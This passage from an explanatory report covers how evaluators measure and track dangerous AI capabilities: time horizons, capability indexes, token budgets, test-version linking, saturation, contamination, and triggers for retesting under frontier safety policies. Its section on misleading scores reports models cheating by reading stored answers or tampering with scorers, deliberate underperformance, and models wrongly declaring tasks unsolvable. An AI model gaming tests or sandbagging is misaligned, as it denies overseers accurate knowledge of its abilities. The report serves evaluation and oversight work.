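How long a task takes also depends on the person's background knowledge. On real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An evaluator who reports results on "eight-hour tasks" should therefore specify what kind of person would need eight hours.

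Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR took the broadly similar trends as support for its main result. A critic replied in Transformer, an AI newsletter, that these other benchmarks share the same weaknesses: many of the times for humans to complete tasks are guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, the similar trends are weaker evidence for METR's main result.

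*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmarks with work inside AI companies, using METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The comparison is loose, because METR had not measured those horizons directly and because employees choose which jobs to give an agent. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the two horizons do not differ by a constant factor, and the result of the messiness test does not carry over to real research.

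It is safest to interpret a horizon narrowly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, with a value that depends on the people timed and the family of tasks. A rising horizon on hacking exercises is good evidence of progress on those exercises, but connecting it to attacks on real companies takes separate evidence.

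### Capability indexes

A horizon needs human timings, which are expensive, and a set of tasks that every model attempts. A capability index needs neither. It uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, often called the Rasch model, every model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

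The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

The formula can compare models that took different tests if other models' results link those tests. Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 50%, and model C took only a hard test and scored 73%. Model B took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. B is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. A is level with the easy test and C is one unit above the hard test, so C is four units above A. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test, which an evaluator could check. With many models and tests, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all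 the scores at once.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. It also gives each benchmark a discrimination, a number that sets how steeply scores rise with ability. According to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index can therefore continue as new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy.

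The units of an index have no meaning outside it. Epoch AI once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150. To give such scores a meaning, *BRIDGE* (2026) first estimates task difficulty from models' results, then uses tasks with known human completion times to convert difficulty into time. The conversion can predict how long people would take on a new benchmark's tasks without timing anyone on them, if difficulty and time are related in the same way there.

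A general index can also miss the capability that matters, because an average over dozens of benchmarks would dilute a gain in exploitation like GLM-5.3's. An evaluator who wants an index of hacking ability should fit one to hacking tests alone. The mix of benchmarks affects the trend too. If most new benchmarks test coding, a model that is especially good at coding will appear to have jumped in general ability.

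### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Suppose a model's horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, over equal periods. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, but steady if we measure it in doublings. Lewis argues that the data cannot determine which description is right, because no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Temperature does have such units, since a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. But if one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, we know the first did better, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better at maths.

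Lewis uses METR's figures to argue that capability isn't proportional to time horizon. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. An index has the same problem, because the choice of a logistic formula makes going from 27% to 50% the same size of step as going from 50% to 73%, and other formulas can fit the scores as well.

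*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) found that difficulty rises unevenly with the time tasks take humans in METR's data. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and their curve predicted results on held-back tasks better than a straight line did. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

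This mattered most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agreed. But Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to expect longer tasks, once someone builds them, to stay on the straight line. If there is another flat stretch between, say, two days and two weeks, models could cross it quickly without improving much.

They also calculated each system's ability directly, as an index would, and rescaled it to minutes, which gave almost the same horizons as METR had published. Lewis found something similar with a cruder method. Each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. So METR's chart is a good record of how well models do on its tasks, even where the conversion into human time is inaccurate.

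Lewis extends the argument to the apparent acceleration in AI capabilities in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it in several measures, around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that the measures may share a distortion. Many new benchmarks that year tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models, and their scores rose more steeply with ability than those of older benchmarks. METR's test has a similar change in its tasks, from very short ones to longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would produce much the same results. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check.

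Some uses of a capability series don't require equal units. To decide which of two models is better at hacking, an evaluator needs only their order. Forecasting that the next model will pass 60% of a set of exercises requires no theory of capability, and neither does setting a threshold based on what a model can do to a stated kind of network. Claims about acceleration, however, require equal units. An evaluator who makes such a claim should check whether it holds on the raw pass rate, on the horizon and on an index, though measures built from the same tasks will tend to agree.

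### Partial progress

When a model fails a long task, evaluators can record how far it got. UK AISI and CAISI did this when they compared Kimi K3 with the best American models. If they had recorded only whether each model finished, they would have needed many more attempts to measure the gap between the models.

Steps also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. A model may pass ten easy steps in minutes and then stop at one that needs a different skill. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of "Cooling Tower", evaluators could learn almost nothing from its step count about its skill with industrial systems. Evaluators can get around this by splitting the attack into subtasks and starting the model at each one in turn. But a model that succeeds at every subtask may still be unable to connect them, because it must also notice what it has found and keep track of it over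 a long attack.

The number of steps a model completes also depends on its token budget. METR's review quotes Folkerts and colleagues, who studied AI agents on multi-step cyberattacks and concluded that newer models probably use fewer tokens to get through the early steps and have deeper specialist skills, which show in whether a model keeps advancing or levels off. Recording the steps completed at several budgets separates these two improvements.

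For tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, the review describes a graded version of the time horizon. Evaluators measure how human scores rise with working time, then look up how long a person would need to match the model's score. A model that gets most of the way to an expert's eight-hour result might count as doing three hours of human work, whereas METR's original method would record a failure. The graded version gets more information from each run, but evaluators must measure human performance at many points instead of one.

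Evaluators can also measure how much help a model needs. The hints in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were a crude version of this. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted help in bits, the unit of information. An expert who has to choose the model's next action from eight options gives 3 bits of help, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A falling count shows that a model is getting closer to succeeding alone, even before it first does. But the count depends on the expert, who may help too early or miss a route that the model would have found.

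### Uplift studies

These measures all test a model by itself, while an uplift study tests how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model or a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well they do. This gives a closer measure of potential harm, particularly where the threat is a novice with an AI adviser, because it includes the participants' mistakes, misunderstandings and lack of practical skill. The laboratory trial of 153 people could therefore show things that a written test could not have.

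Such trials are poorly suited to frequent measurement. Researchers must recruit and supervise people, and biology trials also require laboratory space and weeks of work, so newer models may be out before they finish. Participants who have learned a procedure can't serve as novices again, so each round needs new people.

Small trials also miss real effects. Suppose that 153 people are split roughly evenly into groups with and without AI, and that 5% of those without it would succeed. The trial would have about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if AI raised the success rate to 20%, but only about a one in five chance if AI raised it to 10%. Several such trials in a row could find no significant effect while the true effect grew. Researchers should publish the estimated effect size and its confidence interval, and record which stage each participant reached, since most people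 in both groups may fail the full procedure.

### Cyber, biology and AI research

Hacking suits graded measurement better than the other two fields, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Time horizons on short exercises give a regular series of measurements, and counting the steps completed on simulated networks extends it to longer attacks. The short exercises are becoming too easy. METR's review quotes AISI as finding that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Where exploits differ in seriousness, as they do on ExploitBench, evaluators should record the level a model reached on each flaw as well as the number of flaws it exploited.

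In biology, the time a task takes a person is a misleading guide to its difficulty. A laboratory procedure may take two weeks because cells grow slowly, while its hardest decision takes a minute. Written tests of planning and troubleshooting, scored against experts, are a better basis for repeated measurement and are quick enough to run on every new model. An occasional uplift trial can then show how much the written scores matter in practice. The trial should use a model that has already taken the written tests, so that later models' scores can be compared with those of a model whose practical effect has been measured.

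Automated AI research needs several measures, because the work ranges from fixing code to choosing what to study. Time horizons cover the tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended improvement, such as making a small language model train faster, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the largest sum of money at which a model still does at least as well as people given the same sum. It uses results at every budget, but has no finite value once the model beats people at all of them. Neither measure shows how much faster a laboratory is working. Kwa wrote that measuring this would require recording how long researchers spend writing instructions, waiting for models, checking their output and doing the work themselves.

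Judgement is harder to grade. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recording only whether a design is useful would make this another pass-or-fail test. Evaluators could instead rank the models' designs against designs by junior and senior researchers, which would let them measure improvement before a model produces a useful design.

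## Keeping results comparable when tests and budgets change

To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same tasks, tools and token budget. But this year's models may pass nearly every task in last year's protocol, or run out of tokens while still making progress, so the scores increasingly understate what new models can do. If the evaluator improves the protocol, the new scores are more accurate but no longer comparable with the old ones.

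The remedy is to run both protocols for a time and link their results. The evaluator tests the new model under the old protocol to extend the old series and under the new protocol to start a better one. The evaluator must also test some older models under the new protocol, because if only one model is tested under both, nobody can tell whether the new protocol changes every model's score equally or helps some models more than others.

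### Token budgets

AISI capped its short hacking exercises at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. Until late 2025 the cap seemed to do little harm, because many models lost track of their work or got stuck well before they ran out of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, a security company, had each rerun some of their private exercises with much larger budgets, in AISI's case 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gave the models a tool that condenses earlier work, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, but models released in November 2025 improved more. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

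The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens therefore raised it about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, with a tenth as many additional tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies the same idea to time horizons. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models completed hacking tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to roughly 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

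The line on AISI's chart got steeper because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. If the extra tokens had multiplied every model's horizon by the same number, the line would have moved up without getting steeper. AISI therefore needed results for the older models at the larger budget too, because multiplying all its old results by one factor would not have corrected them.

A token cap lowers success rates most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. For 78 of its own exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve the task. A task twice as long took about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Wasted effort cannot fully explain this, because the comparison used only the most economical successes. When a cap is too low, a model still gets a full attempt at short tasks but has little chance at the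 longest. For example, no model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. On a chart of success against task length, a model limited by its cap looks the same as one that lacks the skill for long tasks.

AISI therefore recommends reporting a capability curve, which gives the score at every budget from small to large. Suppose an older model scores 40% with 2.5 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while a newer one scores 42% and 70%. Testing only with the small budget would hide the newer model's 25-point lead with the large one. The curve also helps readers judge whether the test stopped too soon. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably wouldn't have helped, but if it is still rising, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

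An evaluator can plot a curve from one set of runs by giving the model a large budget, recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and counting the success as a failure at any budget below that number. AISI estimated its horizons from results cut off in this way. The same runs can continue the old series and start a new one. But this method assumes that the model would have behaved the same with a smaller budget. A model that knows it has 50 million tokens may begin with a slower and more thorough plan, and the method would then understate what it could do with 2.5 million. Evaluators could test the assumption by running a few tasks with the smaller budget enforced.

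Evaluators should also report how they divided the tokens among attempts. Fifty million tokens can cover one long attempt or twenty attempts of 2.5 million each. Twenty short attempts give a model more chances to succeed by luck, but none of them is long enough to complete "The Last Ones".

Large budgets are not very expensive for a single run. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a real attacker could easily afford them. The expense for evaluators comes from repeating such runs over many tasks. Irregular has proposed using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets:

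| Cost of each attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $20 |
| $5 | 10 | $10 |
| $15 | 12 | $25 |

The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, so a criminal with many possible targets might choose it. But the model succeeds more often with the largest budget, and an attacker with one valuable target would pay for that. Tests for a dangerous capability should therefore include budgets larger than the one with the lowest cost per success.

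More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, though AISI noted that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit from very large budgets. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. A small budget may therefore be enough for written biology tests, but evaluators would need a few larger runs to confirm this.

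### New versions of a test

A larger budget also makes a test too easy sooner, because models pass more of its tasks, so evaluators eventually have to add harder ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR updated its suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that models could easily pass by cheating.

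At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by AISI. To separate the effects of the tasks and the software, METR tested three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
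|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The margins of error on these horizons are much wider than either difference. However, when METR compared scores task by task on the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, the old software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was almost the same in every combination of software and task suite. If METR had tested only that model, it might have concluded that neither change mattered.

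METR estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models in its original record. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to their software, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. METR used the old software to run the new tasks on two models, including an early version of GPT-4, before their developer withdrew them. An evaluator who waits until a new test is ready may find that the best models for comparison have been withdrawn.

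Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but the estimated trend since 2023 became steeper. Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 57% and 35% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11% longer. These changes cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not improved any faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it did not choose them by a strict rule.

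### Anchors and linking

An anchor is a task or model measured under both the old and new versions of a test to link the two. METR kept about 100 of its original 170 tasks unchanged, and these can serve as anchor tasks. However, old tasks become too easy for new models, and their answers may leak. Anchor models show how a change to the test affects the whole score, but companies withdraw or alter models. Open-weight models are safer because an evaluator can keep a copy.

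Combining results from two versions of a test suite without linking them can be badly misleading. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold on METR's first suite and 59-fold on Time Horizon 1.1. Plotting GPT-4's result from the first suite next to GPT-5's from Time Horizon 1.1 would show 25-fold growth, which matches neither suite.

To link two versions, an evaluator fits an equation to the results of the anchor models:

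g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g converts scores to a suitable scale, and α and β are numbers estimated from the data. For time horizons, g can be the base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. If β is 1, every horizon on the new test differs from the old one by the same factor, and doubling times stay the same. If β is 1.2, each doubling on the old test corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the same models seem to improve 20% faster.

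In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted this equation to the seven models with results on both METR suites. The slope β was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found with the new suite.

Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculated that a sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take an estimated 31 shared models for METR's suites, and 23 for linking MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both estimates assume that the extra models would be as noisy and as widely spread in ability as the existing ones. A panel chosen to cover the whole range of ability could be smaller.

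The spread matters because a few unusual anchors can determine the slope. In the horizons METR published in January 2026, the two versions of GPT-4 are far below the other five shared models. Fitting all seven gives a slope of about 1.26, slightly higher than Costa's value, probably because METR corrected its estimates in March. Fitting only the five newer models gives about 1.03, with horizons about 23% longer on the new suite. So most of the apparent stretching of the scale comes from the two GPT-4 versions.

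Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for models. In that range, which includes GPT-4's horizons of 3 to 9 minutes, a small change in measured ability can produce a large change in the horizon. Multiplying the old horizons by 1.2 may therefore be enough for a rough comparison among recent models, but anyone recalculating the trend since 2023 has to decide how far to trust the GPT-4 results.

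The choice of scale can also change the estimated relationship between two tests. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and found a slope of 1.31 using raw percentages but 0.98 on the logit scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and so allows for the limits at 0% and 100%. But MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its questions and number of answer options as well as its difficulty, and it may measure somewhat different skills, in which case no equation can make the two tests interchangeable.

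Linking also cannot correct an error that both versions share, such as human timings that are too slow. This matters especially for the public record, which relies heavily on METR. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa collected, 52 came from Time Horizon 1.1. Those 52 all depend on the same tasks and methods, so they are not independent evidence about the pace of progress.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

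A test is saturated when the best models succeed so often that it no longer separates them. METR's suite was close to this point in February 2026. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

The error bars on a time horizon widen near the top of a test because few tasks are hard enough to show where success falls to 50%. Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks all take people 16 hours, and an evaluator estimates the horizon from these tasks alone. Assume that the curve relating success to task length has a slope of 0.6, about what METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply. The estimated horizon would be:

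| Tasks passed out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 31 hours |
| 7 | 66 hours |
| 8 | About 160 hours |

Each additional success at least roughly doubles the estimate, and a model that passed all ten would have no finite horizon. METR's real calculation also uses shorter tasks, which makes the result less erratic but more dependent on the assumed shape of the curve. In the analysis for METR described earlier, Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable curves on Opus 4.6. The 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. A curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions on held-back tasks. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

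Adding longer tasks is the direct solution. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement did not last long, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Long tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of their work. At $300 an hour, that would cost nearly a million dollars, not counting task design or failed attempts. And if horizons double every four months, a suite whose longest tasks take 32 hours stays useful only eight months longer than one whose longest tasks take 8 hours.

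Evaluators can save money by estimating how long people would take to do a task instead of timing them, but this makes the results less certain. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals on models' time horizons 14% wider.

METR's next extension came in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it included tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

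Each change of suite also makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. If a later suite gave 110 days, that could look like an acceleration compared with the first figure or a slowdown compared with the second. Telling which is right would require results from both suites for the same models over the same period. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend checking how well human time predicts difficulty for models whenever a suite gains longer tasks. If it predicts difficulty poorly among the new tasks, the improvement may be smaller than a longer horizon suggests.

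### Scores that mislead

A test is contaminated if a model was trained on its tasks or answers. A leak can only affect models that finish training after it, so it usually raises the scores of later models but not earlier ones, which can make progress look faster than it is.

Keeping tasks private reduces this risk, though evaluators must still send them to whoever runs the model. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside provider, it uses only providers that agree not to keep the data. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and METR found that leaving them out generally changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. The change was larger for Opus 4.6, but leaked answers were probably not the main cause. A gap between results on public and private tasks is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove contamination.

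Models also cheat, for example by finding a stored answer or interfering with the program that scores them. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Hacking exercises may be especially prone to it, since they test whether a model can get into a system in ways its designers didn't intend.

How evaluators count cheating can change a score considerably. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 attempts but cheats in 15 of those 60. Its score is 60% if the evaluators ignore the cheating, 45% if they count those attempts as failures, and 53% if they leave them out. The 45% may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also affects the trend. Evaluators should publish the number of cheating attempts so that readers can calculate all three scores.

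A pass rate also doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked skill, refused, gave up early or deliberately underperformed, so evaluators need to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, the tools it used and the results it got. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reviews 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several often declared difficult tasks unsolvable, and two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. Better prompts or different access could eliminate some of these failures without any change in the model's skill.

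Deliberate underperformance is harder to recognise than refusal because a model can make believable mistakes. Warning signs include failing easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind, and doing unusually badly only on dangerous subjects. AISI's search of more than 2,700 transcripts, described earlier, found no unprompted cases, but this is weaker evidence about models that are better at concealment.

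Reading every transcript takes too long, so evaluators usually use software to choose which ones people examine. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs. This review is part of the protocol because it affects scores. If this year's reviewers catch cheating that last year's would have missed, newer models' scores will fall relative to older models' scores for a reason unrelated to skill. Evaluators should therefore keep old transcripts and apply new checks to them too.

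### What to record at every test

Recalculating or linking old results is possible only if the evaluator kept enough detail. When METR corrected its statistical mistake in March 2026, it could recalculate the horizons from the original attempts without running the models again. AISI notes that some organisations still don't consistently report even the limits they place on a test. A record that someone else could use later should include:

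- the exact model version or checkpoint, the date of the test, the reasoning setting and which safeguards were active
- the version of the test, the tasks in it, any changes to them, and whether each human time came from people's attempts or an estimate
- the prompts, tools and scaffold, and how long the evaluators spent on elicitation
- the limits on tokens, time, steps and money, and the number of attempts at each task
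- the result of every attempt, with its cost and the number of tokens used when it succeeded or stopped
- the number of attempts that ended in a refusal, a technical fault, the model giving up or the budget running out
- suspected cases of cheating or deliberate underperformance, how reviewers looked for them and how they counted them
- which tasks or answers are public, and since when
- the anchor tasks and models, with their results under both the old and the new protocol
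- the code and statistical method behind the published scores, with a dated list of corrections
- the full transcripts, stored securely if they contain dangerous information or private tasks

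## Deciding when to test again

Evaluators cannot run a full set of dangerous capability tests on every version of a model, so they need triggers, which are dates, events or amounts of progress that require a new test. Each new test should happen before models can improve by more than the safety margin, which is the gap between the capability level that requires action and the level judged dangerous.

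### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Gradual improvement from any source, including better agent software and lower prices | Anything that happens between two dates |
| Growth in training compute | Larger training runs, which a developer can plan tests around | Better training methods, data and tools that need little extra compute |
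| A new checkpoint or fine-tune | Changes that the developer makes to the weights | Fine-tuning by other people, and improvements that leave the weights alone |
| A new tool or wider access | New abilities and new users that the developer introduces | Tools that other people build |
| A cheap test crossing a line | Improvement from any source, if the cheap test measures it | Narrow improvements in skills outside the cheap test |
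| An incident or pattern of use | Abilities that evaluators did not think to test or failed to elicit | Private misuse, and anything that nobody has tried yet |

Training compute is a less reliable trigger for retesting than it used to be. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor but more than doubled its scores on exploitation, so a rule that required a test only after a fourfold increase in training compute may well have missed the improvement. Testing on a fixed date does not depend on anyone noticing or admitting a change, and outsiders can easily check whether the evaluator kept to the date.

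A checkpoint trigger needs a rule about which checkpoints count, because a developer saves many during training and most differ little from the one before. Evaluators can use a short test to select them. For example, they might give every candidate 50 short hacking exercises with a small token limit, and run the full test on any that score above 40%. They would choose the 40% threshold based on how earlier models did on both tests.

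The screening score that triggers the full test can become too high even if nobody changes it. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so a new model that scores 35% on the screening test may do much better on the full test than an old model with the same score. Evaluators should therefore occasionally run the full test on a model that scored too low to trigger it.

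### Monitoring after release

Once a model is public, its users make far more attempts than any evaluator can, so they are likely to get rare successes that a test of ten attempts would miss. The developer may not hear about these successes, but monitoring gives it a chance to find them.

Signs that it may be time to test again include a user succeeding at a task that the model failed in testing, independent programmers publishing a much better scaffold, and agents working for much longer without help. Developers can also track how many requests their misuse filters block. They should compare that number with the number of users, because if both double, the model may not have changed.

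Evaluators should rerun a task the model failed if even one credible report shows the model succeeding at it, since success is much stronger evidence than failure. A period without such reports means little, particularly for an open-weight model, which people can run without the developer seeing what it does.

Developers' policies already provide for some of this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes monitoring after release as a source for its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. For monitoring to prompt new capability tests, a developer should also write down in advance which findings would require one, and how soon.

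### The rules as they stand

The early policies called for new tests after fixed amounts of progress. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of training, so tripling both is a ninefold increase. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* replaced these amounts with a plan to test the most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

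Anthropic's threshold for testing again was a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of accumulated post-training improvements. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter cycle had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability test results for every model the report covers. These include all its public models and any internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already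 analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when its staff start using the model, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline. The rule for public releases refers to earlier analyses of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. It does not mention hacking, although outside evaluators have recorded some of the fastest progress in that field.

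Google's current rules tie testing mainly to events. Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After a post-training run, it examines various checkpoints for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may add light versions of its dangerous capability tests. A later version needs another full assessment if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

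Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change these thresholds. It may also change a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable. This is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it could become a way to avoid acting, so Google should publish its reasons each time.

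OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests during development and before the deployments it covers. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts carry out occasional deeper studies, partly to check that the automated tests still work.

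Testing during development matters because OpenAI's "Critical" level applies before release. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra internally, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had waited until just before release to test, it might have continued development past the point where its own policy required it to stop.

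The law gives some of these policies more force. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code also provides for lighter tests at trigger points, which a company can define by factors such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access. For their most capable models on the market, signatories must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

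California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for incident reports. None of these rules sets a date for repeating a capability test.

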